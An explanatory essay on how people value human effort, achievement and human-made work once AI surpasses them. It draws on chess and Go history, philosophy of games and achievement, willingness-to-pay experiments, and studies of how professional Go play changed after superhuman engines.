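# What People Value About Human Effort Once AI Outperforms Them

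## The question and how it can be measured

Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about twenty years, but people still play each other and others still watch. In November 2026, Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov met in Geneva for the human world championship. In the sixth game, Sindarov gave up a rook for a lesser piece on move 13. Gukesh came under pressure on the board and on the clock, blundered on move 23 and lost two moves later (Lichess, *WCC 2026 Round 6*, 2026). The journalist Francisco Toro notes in Persuasion that chess programs catch mistakes like that within seconds. A spectator with a phone could therefore know more about the position than either player.

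The question is what people still value in human effort when a machine does the task better. It first came up in board games and now comes up with stories, pictures, software and much paid work.

### From Deep Blue to 2026

Two matches mark the change from human to computer superiority at chess. In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in New York. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 a year earlier. According to IBM's history, *Deep Blue*, no computer had previously won a match against a reigning champion under standard tournament time controls. Kasparov (2017), in *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, recalls that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second against his own two or three. In 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and nobody has staged a major match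 between a champion and a computer since.

Computers took longer to beat the best players at Go, a board game with far more possible positions. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, in Seoul. AlphaGo won four of the five games, which surprised even its makers, as Google later admitted. Lee retired from professional play in 2019, saying that with AI around he could never be the top player.

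The gap between chess engines and humans has kept growing. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882 and the best engines above 3600. These are Elo ratings, so the gap between two players predicts the weaker side's average score, which is 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)) points per game. With a gap of 718, the human should expect about one and a half points in a hundred games. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but no plausible correction would make the human competitive.

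Outside board games, AI systems in late 2026 write software, interview job applicants, document medical visits and help read medical images (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). *Creative destruction*, the paper that lists these uses, also reports an experiment in which buyers offered more for small computer games that an AI designed alone than for games that creative professionals designed with an AI's help.

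Stafford takes comfort from chess. People kept playing after machines became better at it than they were, so he concludes that performance is not what gives an activity its meaning. He says we like to play and want to see the best human win. In an interview in *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026), former world champion Viswanathan Anand similarly says that even casual fans of a sport want to know who is best.

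That is probably right about chess, but chess is an easy case because nobody needs the moves for anything outside the game. A patient does need the diagnosis, and a reader may or may not need the novel to come from a person. We have to separate the things a person might value before we can learn anything about those cases from chess.

### Three kinds of value and four roles

*Outcome value* is what a result is worth to someone regardless of who or what produced it. For example, most people want the reading of a medical scan to be correct.

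*Process value* is the value people place on having done something themselves, or in a certain way. In *How can humans prosper in the AI era?*, chess grandmaster Judit Polgar and Rubik's Cube inventor Ernő Rubik (2026) grant that robots solve puzzles more efficiently, but they fear losing the experience of thinking, failing and discovering. If a robot solves your cube for you, you get the result without that experience.

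*Provenance value* is the value an audience or buyer places on something because another person made or did it. It is easily confused with outcome value, since buyers may choose human work only because they expect it to be better. Conlon and Schwardmann distinguish two reasons humans might keep a role in production. Humans may have better taste and so make better products, or consumers may want a person involved for its own sake. Only the second is provenance value, and the test is whether buyers still prefer human work when they know the machine's version is just as good.

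How much each kind matters depends on a person's role in the activity. People can be players or makers, audience members, buyers, or workers who earn a living from it, and the same person can want different things in each role.

A woman who dreads giving a speech at her sister's wedding might gladly let an AI write one that gets a laugh. As a guest at a friend's wedding, she might feel cheated to learn that the best man's memories came from a chatbot. If she hires a speechwriter for her father, who is no writer, she might care about the fee and whether he can read the speech without stumbling. And if she writes speeches for a living, cheap AI drafts threaten her income, even if she found one useful for her own speech. These wishes are consistent, but if a survey asked her whether wedding speeches should be human work, her answer would depend on which situation she had in mind.

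Conlon and Schwardmann observed something like this split under controlled conditions. In the first of their three studies, 296 people each designed computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent, and then shopped for games that other participants or an AI had designed. Of these people, 81 percent were at least moderately proud of their own game, and 71.5 percent were willing to pay for a personal link to it. On average, they would have paid 41 cents to do the design task rather than skip it. But when they shopped, they offered an average of 47 cents for a game that the AI had designed alone and 37 cents for one that a person had designed. If buyers across a market made similar choices, they would tend to eliminate the design work that these participants enjoyed.

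Makers received whatever their buyer offered, which averaged 37 cents, so most of the 41 cents could be pay they expected rather than pleasure in the work. The payments for a link are better evidence of process value, because a link earns its owner nothing.

### Asking people

The simplest way to find out what people value is to ask them for *ratings*. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the same short story, presented as representative of the author Jason Brown's work. They told half of the readers that ChatGPT had written it and let the rest assume that Brown had. GPT-4 had in fact written the story. Readers then rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with seven statements, such as that the narrator sounds authentic or that the story deserves a place in a top literary journal. Ratings can show which qualities people see in a work and how a label changes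 that perception, but not whether people would give up anything for those qualities. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of how people value AI-written text, attributes rating scales' poor record of predicting behaviour to the fact that raters give up nothing.

Researchers can also ask people directly what they want or would do. Economists call the answer a *stated preference*, to distinguish it from a *revealed preference*, which they infer from choices or payments. Abel and Johnson collected both. After readers said what they would pay to finish the story, Abel and Johnson asked them whether they would have paid a different amount for the other kind of author. Stated preferences can show what people endorse and why they think they endorse it, but they cannot show that people will act accordingly.

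Stated preferences are still evidence of what people value, and revealed preferences have limits. Abel and Johnson point out that their readers chose in private, whereas in ordinary life some people might pay extra for human writing to be seen doing so. Much of what falls under process value also has no market. For example, nobody sells the chance to write your own wedding speech, so we mostly have to rely on what people say about it.

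### Making the answer cost something

In an *incentivised* study, the answers have real consequences, usually money. Such a study can show that people keep a preference when they have to pay for it, but not that they would keep it at a higher price or in a different setting. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers, for example, were spending cents on a minute or so of play.

These studies usually try to measure *willingness to pay*, the most a person would give up to have a thing. If the seller charges whatever you name, you will name less than your maximum. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a solution, which experimenters now call the BDM method. You state the most you would pay, and a random draw then sets the price. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) defines the rule formally, with the buyer getting the product and paying the random price p if the stated value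 v is at least p. Because the number you state affects whether you buy but not the price, you have no reason to understate it.

Conlon and Schwardmann drew the price with a spinner that landed between $0 and $1. Suppose a game is worth 40 cents to you and every price from 0 to 100 cents is equally likely. The table gives your gain in cents (the game's worth to you minus the price) for three possible answers.

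| You state | Price 10 | Price 30 | Price 50 | Price 70 | Average over all prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 40 (honest) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 6 |

If something is worth 40 to you, understating its value makes you miss the chance to buy it at 30, and overstating it makes you pay 50 if that price comes up. Misstating the value makes no difference at any other price in the table, so the honest answer does at least as well whichever price the spinner lands on.

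The table also shows a weakness, which is that stating your true value pays best but a careless answer costs you very little. If the game is worth 40 cents to you, misstating that value by 20 cents costs only 2 cents on average. The penalty shrinks with the square of the error, so a 5-cent error costs about an eighth of a cent.

Researchers dispute how well the method works in practice. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) tested it on an object whose value everyone knew. He gave 150 people in a Potsdam laboratory a virtual object to sell. If they kept it, the experimenter would pay half of them 60 units for it and the other half 30. They named a minimum price, and the computer drew an offer between 0 and 100. The right answer was to ask for what the object was worth, but only 14 of the 150 did. The average asking price was 73 for the 60-unit object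 and 54 for the 30-unit one.

Späth suspects that people misunderstood the task, since those who spent longer on the instructions more often got the answer right. Low stakes may also have contributed. A unit was worth one euro cent, so by the arithmetic above, a seller who asked 73 instead of 60 lost less than a cent on average. Two earlier laboratory experiments that Späth reviews had similarly poor results, with 17 and 8 percent of people naming the correct value, but in a field experiment in Uganda about 86 percent did. Some theorists doubt that the method always reveals true values even in theory. However, *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2020) cites earlier research in which BDM figures did not differ significantly from those based on real purchases.

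Späth concludes that the method suits comparisons but should not be trusted for exact amounts, at least with instructions as minimal as his. In his data, a true difference of 30 units was measured as 19, so the method got the direction right but understated the difference. A BDM study that finds a human label adds little or nothing to what people will pay may therefore have missed a small real preference.

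There must also be a real chance that the purchase will go through. *Artificial Aesthetics* gave participants a $15 bonus to bid with but never executed the bids, so it classes its results as hypothetical or weakly incentivised. Participants can bid something other than money. Abel and Johnson ran the method twice, once with a fifty-cent bonus and once with up to six minutes of typing work, because a few cents mean less to some people than to others.

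### Watching what people do

Sales data show what people buy with their own money at ordinary prices. *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that AI-generated assets are flooding online marketplaces while customers prefer the human-made ones. Such data cannot show why, because the maker, the quality and the marketing all vary together. Buyers may be avoiding AI-made products or merely bad ones. Conlon and Schwardmann built an artificial market because no natural market varies only the human involvement.

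Participation data are counts of players, games, tournaments or viewers. They are plentiful for chess. ChessBase's *Chess by the Numbers* (2026) describes more than a decade of records on ratings, tournaments and national federations from FIDE, the international chess federation, and commercial chess websites publish their own totals. Such data can show that people keep spending time on an activity, but they cannot show how machines affected it, because other causes were also at work. The chess boom, for example, owes much to the pandemic and a Netflix series.

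Stafford describes a study by Strittmatter and colleagues that compared 125 years of professional chess moves with an engine's choices. Game records like these can show whether human play improved once engines became available, but not why people still play. Economic models can show what would happen to wages and jobs if people valued human involvement to a given degree, but researchers have to estimate that degree from other evidence.

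## Why effort might matter: accounts from philosophy and psychology

Philosophers were asking why people choose to do things the hard way long before a computer could beat a professional at Go. Their accounts mostly concern process value. Psychologists have mostly studied provenance value, by telling people different stories about how an object was made and asking how much they value it. These accounts lead to different expectations about a world with superhuman machines, so the evidence can help us choose between them.

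### Unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits summarized his definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" in *The Elements of Sport* (1973). He defended the same definition in his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, which sides with the insect in Aesop's fable who played all summer while the ant worked.

Golf illustrates the longer version. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, a goal you can describe without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the most efficient method, which is to carry the ball over and drop it in. The golfer accepts those rules because they make playing golf possible.

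Suits illustrates this with two travellers. A rule forbids travelling from A to C through B, although B is safe and on the quickest route. Smith wants to hear a concert at C, so he starts a petition against the rule. Jones has no particular interest in being at C and refuses to sign, because he is in a race whose whole point is to get there without passing through B.

A chess engine is like the road through B. It is a more efficient way to reach checkmate, but the rules forbid it. If players cared about efficiency, they would not have accepted the rules, so on this account a stronger engine gives them no reason to stop playing. It does make cheating easier. In the passages from the book quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), Suits argues that nobody can really win a game without playing it, or play it without obeying its rules. A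 player who secretly consults an engine may take the prize money but has not won at chess. We should therefore expect players to object strongly to engines used in secret and hardly at all to engines used openly.

The definition doesn't explain why anyone would want to play. Suits answers that games let people develop abilities that ordinary life gives them little or no chance to use. He points out that a good golf swing is useless outside golf. He thinks spectators need something to admire, and that almost any skill will do, even swallowing goldfish. Neither motive requires the player to be better than a machine.

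Suits imagined a utopia where machines do all the labour and argued that its inhabitants would spend their time playing games. One of them could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill. The philosopher Thomas Hurka discusses this case in Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, and adds a farmer who harvests by hand only because he cannot afford a mechanical harvester. The farmer is not playing a game, because he would gladly use the machine if he could.

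If someone gives him the harvester and he cares only about the crop, he will use it. If he keeps cutting by hand because he likes the work, he has started to play a game, although his movements are the same as before. Automation should divide people this way in any trade it reaches, and the number who carry on unpaid would give a rough idea of how many liked the work for itself.

Suits's definition covers less than his utopia suggests. In *Do we need a definition of games?*, Eichberg complains that Suits drew the definition from golf, races and chess, and that he dismissed ring-around-the-rosie as a kind of dance. Much of what people might want to keep for themselves, such as singing with friends or telling a child a story, isn't centred on an obstacle either, so we can't use the definition to predict anything about those activities.

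### Difficulty and competence

Hurka accepts the definition and asks why playing well is worth anything. He answers that good games are difficult, that succeeding at something difficult is good in itself, and that loving the difficulty for its own sake is a further good.

He makes part of this precise with a toy model. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit of value, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are therefore worth seven units. The seven could instead form a pyramid, with four goals at the bottom, two in the middle that each depend on two of those, and one at the top that depends on all the rest. The bottom goals would then be worth one unit each, the middle ones three each and the top one seven, for a total of 17. Someone who reached the top goal without the intermediate steps, say by pressing a button, would get the same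 result but only one unit of value.

Hurka admits that the numbers are only illustrative, but the model shows how a tool could improve the outcome while removing most of what was good about the process of reaching it.

Hurka also finds something missing from Suits's utopia. He thinks that producing a real good, as farmers do when they feed people and doctors do when they cure them, makes the activity itself better. If a button could do both jobs, people might still go through the procedures of farming or medicine as a game, but they would no longer be feeding or curing anyone who needed it. On this view, superhuman machines don't reduce the value of playing chess, because its results were always trivial, but they would take away much of the value of practicing medicine, even for a doctor who enjoyed every step.

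Gwen Bradford has the most developed theory of why difficulty matters. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises her book *Achievement*, which defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. Climbing Everest is an achievement under this definition, but taking a helicopter to the summit is not. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes people who reach a result with no idea what they are doing.

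To explain why this is valuable, Bradford draws on perfectionism, the theory that exercising characteristically human capacities is good for its own sake. Reason is the usual example. She adds the will, which people exercise whenever they make an effort.

Bradford finds support for the value of difficulty in hobbies. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and she argues that leisure shows what we think is worth doing for its own sake. These examples are suggestive, but they don't separate difficulty from other attractions, since a home baker may like the smell, the company in the kitchen or the chance to leave out the salt. Bradford does not claim that difficulty outweighs everything else, and she sees no reason to go back to washing clothes by hand when more valuable achievements are available.

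On Bradford's theory, a better machine doesn't diminish the achievement of a person who doesn't use it. Climbing a mountain is as hard as it was before helicopters. But a novelist who lets an AI solve the hard parts of a plot has achieved less, even if the novel is better for it. In her review of Bradford's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nomy Arpaly similarly says that writing a dissertation has a value that would be absent if you got the same knowledge from a magic pill.

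Arpaly also raises the problem of poets who write superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, with no effort of will. If effort is what makes an achievement valuable, it is hard to see what those poets have achieved.

*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) develops this kind of doubt into a full objection. Hirji borrows two siblings from Virginia Woolf, William and Judith, who are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, and writes classics, while Judith, held back by household chores and a forced marriage, manages a few middling sonnets on scraps of paper. Because Judith struggled more, Bradford's theory gives her achievement more essential value than William's, and more than it would have had if she had been free to write well. Hirji finds this perverse, because the sad thing about Judith's life is that she never got to write the poems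 she was capable of.

Hirji considers Bradford's replies that William's poems may be more valuable to the world without being a greater achievement for him, and that it is impressive that Judith wrote anything. Hirji agrees that Judith achieved something by force of will, but argues that it was not a poetic achievement, because most of the difficulty lay outside the writing.

Hirji's other main example is a violinist who, after months of practice, plays a very difficult piece with ease, and is proud partly of that ease. She concludes that an achievement tests the limit of some human capacity, and that the will is only one such capacity. She also concludes that a creative capacity shows itself fully only in a good product.

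The disagreement matters for AI tools. Suppose Judith had one machine to do her housework and another to write her sonnets. On Bradford's account, both machines would reduce the effort behind the poems, and so their value as achievements. On Hirji's, the housework machine would let Judith achieve more as a poet, while the sonnet machine would stop her achieving anything as one. If most people share Hirji's intuition, they should be happy to hand over the chores around an activity but resist handing over its core.

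Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, also denies that difficulty is just the amount of intense effort someone expends. In earlier work that Hirji discusses, he counted an activity as difficult if an average adult would be likely to fail at it. AI makes that standard ambiguous, because an average adult would probably fail to write a good sonnet alone but might succeed with a chatbot. Von Kriegstein distinguishes talent, which adds to an achievement, from outside advantages such as wealth, which don't, and a chatbot seems more like an outside advantage.

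### Being the best

None of this addresses Lee Sedol's reason for giving up professional Go, which was that he could no longer be the best.

The philosopher Brett Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that being the best is worth much in itself. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, one would still be the greatest of all time, but nobody would be impressed. Karlan thinks most of the value lies in how well someone plays. He also thinks Lee Sedol was wrong to compare himself with AlphaGo. A fighter jet could beat Usain Bolt over 400 metres, but that doesn't make Bolt's running less of an achievement. Karlan argues that AlphaGo achieves nothing when it wins, because playing Go isn't hard for it and it probably lacks the beliefs and desires needed to act for reasons.

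Thinking differs from running in that people have always known that horses are faster, but until recently they had no rival at reasoning. Karlan argues that this difference doesn't matter to perfectionists, because they value capacities that are characteristic of humans, whether or not anyone else has them. On this view, if aliens with wills like ours arrived, exercising our own would be as good as before.

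I doubt that argument will console everyone it is meant for. It concerns what players have reason to feel, and Karlan grants that people might give up Go whatever philosophers tell them. We would need the game's records to know how many do. Lee's case is weak evidence, since Karlan notes that Lee may also have had political reasons for leaving Korean professional Go.

Karlan also considers other philosophers' worry that AI tutors and aids will make hard things too easy to count as achievements. He answers that people are far from the limits of most skills, so the best of them will use the help to attempt harder things. His answer works well for contests, where opponents get the same help and winning stays just as hard. It is less reassuring for someone who writes alone, with no opponent to keep raising the standard.

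Karlan takes displacement more seriously. Before AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, working out a protein's structure from its sequence took skill and ingenuity. Universities paid people to do it because biologists needed the answers. People could still learn the skill and practise it as a game, but he doubts anyone would pay them a salary for it. Process value can therefore survive in full while the jobs disappear.

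His last concern was that wealthy players would train with AI and leave everyone else behind. He thought this especially likely in Go, because he expected companies to keep the strongest programs to themselves. He was wrong about that, because KataGo, a free program that plays above human level on a good home computer, was already available when his paper appeared in 2023.

### The Kasparov reply

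Garry Kasparov drew a more hopeful lesson from his own defeat. He argues that machines that replaced manual labour let people concentrate on developing their minds, and that intelligent machines will take over the "more menial aspects of cognition" and leave us free for curiosity, creativity, beauty and joy. A philosopher who found this argument attractive in 2017 calls it the Kasparov reply in Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023) and explains what has gone wrong with it.

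The reply depends on the assumption that the tasks machines can do differ from the tasks worth keeping for ourselves. But by early 2023 ChatGPT had produced a philosophy answer that the philosopher would have given a B, and an AI-generated picture had won an art contest. According to the post, it is also a mistake to conclude that people are redundant at any task a machine can do. As machines improve, people will need skill in deciding what to delegate and what to keep doing themselves even when a machine could do it.

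Kasparov's own career supports the criticism. Chess was never menial, and machines mastered it before they could do most office work. If people moved on from each activity as machines took it over, they would have stopped playing chess after 1997. A weaker version of the reply, that people will hand over what bores them, may still be right, but what bores people has little to do with what machines are good at.

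### Effort, love and uniqueness in experiments

Philosophers can argue that effort ought to matter. Whether it changes how people value an object is something psychologists can test.

In 2004 Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz, Leaf Van Boven and William Altermatt proposed that people use effort as a shortcut for judging quality, which they called the effort heuristic. They gave everyone the same poem but told some readers it had taken the poet 4 hours and others that it had taken 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher and thought it was worth more money. In another experiment people compared two paintings, one said to have taken 4 hours and the other 26, with the times swapped for half of the participants. People tended to prefer whichever painting they believed had taken longer. A third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour said to have taken 15 or 110 hours to make. The stated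 time made more difference when the picture was blurry, which suggests that people rely on effort most when they can't see the quality for themselves.

Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the poem and painting experiments in a 2023 paper, with mixed results, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the original findings. If the heuristic is real, people should mark down AI work because it looks effortless, but less so when they can judge its quality properly. That would not strictly be provenance value, because a reader who trusts a poem more after learning it took 18 hours is guessing that it is a better poem.

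Effort may affect how people value something differently when the effort is their own. In a 1959 study described in Big Think, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that people thought better of a group after a more severe initiation. Their explanation was that nobody likes to believe they suffered for something of little worth.

Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found a milder version in 2012, which they named the IKEA effect. Some participants assembled a plain IKEA storage box and others received one ready-made. Under the BDM method, builders bid an average of 78 cents for their box and non-builders 48 cents. In an origami experiment, people bid 23 cents for a figure they folded themselves, while others bid 5 cents for the same amateur work and 27 cents for figures folded by experts. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish the object or had to take it apart.

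In the origami bids, only the folders placed extra value on their work, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to sell what they enjoy making. The bids also suggest that people can still enjoy making something themselves when a machine can make a better version. It is less clear how much of the work people must do themselves to value the result, since most of Conlon and Schwardmann's designers valued games that they had only instructed an AI to build.

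The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom (2012) asked why an original artwork is worth more than a perfect duplicate. In five experiments, people read about objects, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, that someone had duplicated in various circumstances. Newman and Bloom concluded that people value an original painting because it records a unique creative act and because the artist physically touched it. Most AI images would lack both qualities. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, so nobody had to pay for an original.

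Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer (2015) found in four studies that people thought products more attractive when they were labelled as handmade. They traced much of this effect to a feeling that handmade products contain love, and this explanation held when they controlled for perceived effort, quality and uniqueness. People were more inclined to buy handmade gifts than machine-made ones for someone they loved, but not for a more distant acquaintance. If love explains the effect, the human premium should be largest for gifts and small for routine purchases such as a replacement kettle.

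Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni (2021) offered a different explanation. They found that people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly when a product is symbolic, meaning that it expresses something about its owner. They argue that people want such products to be unique and associate human work with uniqueness. That association made sense when the alternative was factory robots making identical goods. But generative AI can make a different picture for every customer, so if uniqueness is all that buyers want, they should be content with an AI-generated picture.

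### What the evidence could show

Several of these accounts could be true at once, for different people or activities. They still make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and researchers have since tested some of them on AI-made works by changing only the label or by varying how exclusive a work is.

| What value depends on | Who suggests it | What we should see once machines are better | What would count against it |
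|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Bradford, Hurka; Kruger and colleagues for audiences | People keep doing hard things unaided, and take less pride in results when AI removes the hard part. Audiences mark down work that looks quick. | Pride and ratings stay the same however little effort the work took. |
| Being the best | Lee Sedol | Top players lose heart and spectators prefer to watch engines. | Human contests keep their players and audiences although everyone knows engines are stronger. |
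| A mind behind the work | Newman and Bloom; Fuchs and colleagues | An AI label lowers the value of identical work, especially art and gifts, even when buyers can judge the quality. | The label stops mattering once buyers can judge the quality. |
| Scarcity | Granulo and colleagues | One-off AI works do as well as one-off human works, and mass copies lose value whoever made the original. | Buyers pay more for human work even when the AI work is just as rare. |
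| Having done it oneself | Suits; Norton and colleagues | Makers carry on and value their own work above better machine work, though buyers don't. | Makers switch to the machine's version as soon as it is better and cheap. |

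## How professional play changed after engines became unbeatable

Professional Go players have played better since 2016 than they did before. Lee Sedol retired once he could no longer be the best, but the professionals who continued learned by studying the engines. Tournament rules forbid engines during a game, so unless players cheat, they have improved at playing unaided.

Game results alone can't show whether professional play as a whole has changed. Every game has a winner and a loser, so if all professionals improve together, their average win rate stays at 50 percent. Researchers need an outside standard, and a superhuman engine provides one because it can evaluate a game from 1950 as easily as one from last week.

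### Scoring seventy years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. In each position they had the engine choose a move of its own. They then compared how often the two moves would lead to a win, using 10,000 simulated game patterns for every human move, or 58 billion in all. With win rates in percent, the score is:

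decision quality = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the player's move)

A move scores 100 if it is as good as the engine's. If the engine's move would win 54 percent of the time and the player's move 51 percent, the player's move scores 97.

Shin and colleagues measured novelty without an engine. In each game, they found the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, because they studied only the first 60 moves. A game that first differs at move 10 therefore scores 50, and one that first differs at move 20 scores 40. Because the database grows every year, it gets harder to play a new sequence early in a game, so one would expect novelty scores to drift downwards.

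It drifted downwards for decades, then jumped after AlphaGo. Decision quality had hardly changed in 66 years, then rose sharply at about the same time. The table gives average quality in percentage points, relative to an ordinary move before AI. A "novel move" is the first move in a game that departs from all earlier games.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
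| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AI, novel moves were usually slightly worse than familiar ones. Afterwards they were almost as good. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved human decisions partly by encouraging players to try new things, but their figures support only a weak version of this claim. Each game has one novel move among the 60 they scored. Novel moves improved by about half a point more than other moves, which raises the quality of the average move by less than a hundredth of a point. New openings might also have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handle better, but the calculation doesn't measure that effect, and the paper leaves the causal chain to future research.

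### Did they just memorise the engine's moves?

Players may have improved by memorizing the engine's moves, which would affect how much their improvement is worth. Bradford's definition of achievement requires competence, and a player who recites an opening without knowing why it works has shown less competence than one who worked out the moves.

Shin and colleagues tried five ways of ruling this out:

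- They threw out the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total. The remaining moves had still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games have left every earlier game behind, so nobody can have memorised the right reply to the whole position. Quality still rose in moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line. Those improved too.
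- They recalculated novelty using only novel moves that differed from the engine's choice, and found the same jump.
- They added 600,000 moves from games the engine played against itself and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory. Anything players had copied from such games would then no longer count as new, but the novelty trend hardly changed.

The test of later moves can miss memorised moves. Much of a Go opening consists of separate exchanges in the four corners, so a player can use a memorised corner sequence in a game that is new as a whole. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be its second choice, which players can memorise too. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't be the sole explanation. That seems right, but players could still be memorising a lot.

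### Newer, but more alike

Go players have developed standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, over centuries. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracks these sequences across about 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The study defines a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. It counts only the first corner the players fought over in each game, because stones already on the board affect play in later corners. It compares games before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first superhuman Go program available to the public.

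The patterns that had been popular soon went out of use. One that had almost never appeared before became the most popular, and its share rose to 18.7 percent. The four most common patterns together had made up 8 to 13 percent of play for about 15 years, but their share rose to 37 percent after Leela's release.

The four commonest patterns are only part of the picture, so Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. You square the share of each pattern and add up the squares:

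H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The inverse, 1/H, is the *effective number* of patterns, meaning how many equally common patterns would produce the same index. The first two rows of the table are made-up examples.

| Shares | Index H | Effective number (1/H) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten patterns with 10% each | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 10 |
| One pattern with 55%, nine with 5% each | 0.3025 + 0.0225 = 0.325 | about 3 |
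| Professional Go before Leela | about 0.005 | about 200 |
| Professional Go soon after | about 0.05 | about 20 |

Both made-up examples have ten patterns, but in the second, players mostly choose the same one. Professional Go changed in a similar way. Players still use more than 20 patterns, including plenty of rare ones, but the variety you would meet in practice shrank to about a tenth of what it had been. The index is especially sensitive to favourites. A pattern with an 18.7 percent share contributes 0.035 on its own, which is most of the 0.05 total.

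The best players converged most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same ten made up 4 percent and 2.5 percent. Engines suggest moves without explanations, and Choi and colleagues think strong players are better able to work out why a suggestion is good and what to do next. Strong players may also just prepare more thoroughly.

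One team found more novelty and the other more uniformity in the same years. These findings are compatible because novelty is measured against past games and uniformity against other games of the same period. If players replace their old moves with the same new ones, their games become both more novel and more uniform.

The teams also measured different things, since Shin and colleagues tracked play across the whole board and Choi and colleagues tracked play in one corner. If players used only 20 patterns in each of the four corners, they could still combine them in 20⁴ = 160,000 ways, before counting the different orders of play. A game can therefore be unlike any other even when every corner follows a common pattern.

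Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, sorted 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 by their first two moves and found that AI had a modest effect. Variety in these openings was lowest in 1996 and 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose somewhat when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. Players in the early 1930s had been far more adventurous, though most of their new openings disappeared after the Second World War. Beheim found that variety has been lowest when players formed a few very large communities, where everyone can quickly settle on the same ideas.

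Beheim's results conflict less with those of Choi and colleagues than they seem to. The first two stones usually go in different corners, so his measure mostly captures where players start rather than how they fight over a corner afterwards. AI seems to have changed the fights much more than the starting points. Still, his history is a good reason not to treat the years just before 2017 as the natural state of Go.

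Players who liked to have their own opening style also lost process value as openings became less varied. Choi and colleagues conclude that professionals now put the engine's evaluations ahead of their own characteristics and preferences, at least early in the game. Beheim points out that engines recommend moves without regard to elegance or excitement, because they are designed only to win.

### Why the opening improved most

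In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), the same four researchers, Choi, Kang and colleagues, used the engine Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, the average move's win probability was 2.47 percentage points below that of the engine's best move. Afterwards the gap was 0.76 points smaller. Each player makes 15 of those 30 moves, so a player's total loss over them fell from about 37 points to about 26.

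Players also made a third fewer moves that lost them 10 points or more, and their biggest mistake in a game became about a fifth smaller.

Choi and colleagues then extended the analysis to later moves and found that the effect faded. They compared the gains of players under 27 with those of older players, assuming that younger players used the engines more. The younger players gained 0.203 points a move more over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more over the first 180. The second average includes the first 30 moves, so if we take both averages at face value, the extra gain in moves 31 to 180 was (180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150, or about 0.02 points a move. This is roughly a tenth of the extra gain in the first 30.

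One explanation is that players memorised what they could. The opening is the only phase that repeats often enough to prepare at home. After Leela's release, younger players drew 3.1 percentage points ahead of older ones in how often they chose the engine's top move. The lead was only 1.8 points when any of its top five moves counted, as one would expect if younger players were remembering particular recommendations. According to *The dual edges of AI*, professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, where they can't prepare. Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor whom Graham quotes in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, says top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind the engines' moves.

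Choi and colleagues instead favour the explanation that players had the most to learn about the opening. With few stones on the board, there are too many possibilities to calculate, so players had relied on conventions, some of which were wrong. Later in the game there are fewer options, and professionals could already evaluate them fairly well. Shin and colleagues found improvement after move 20 and in replies to unexpected moves, which fits this explanation better than pure memorisation.

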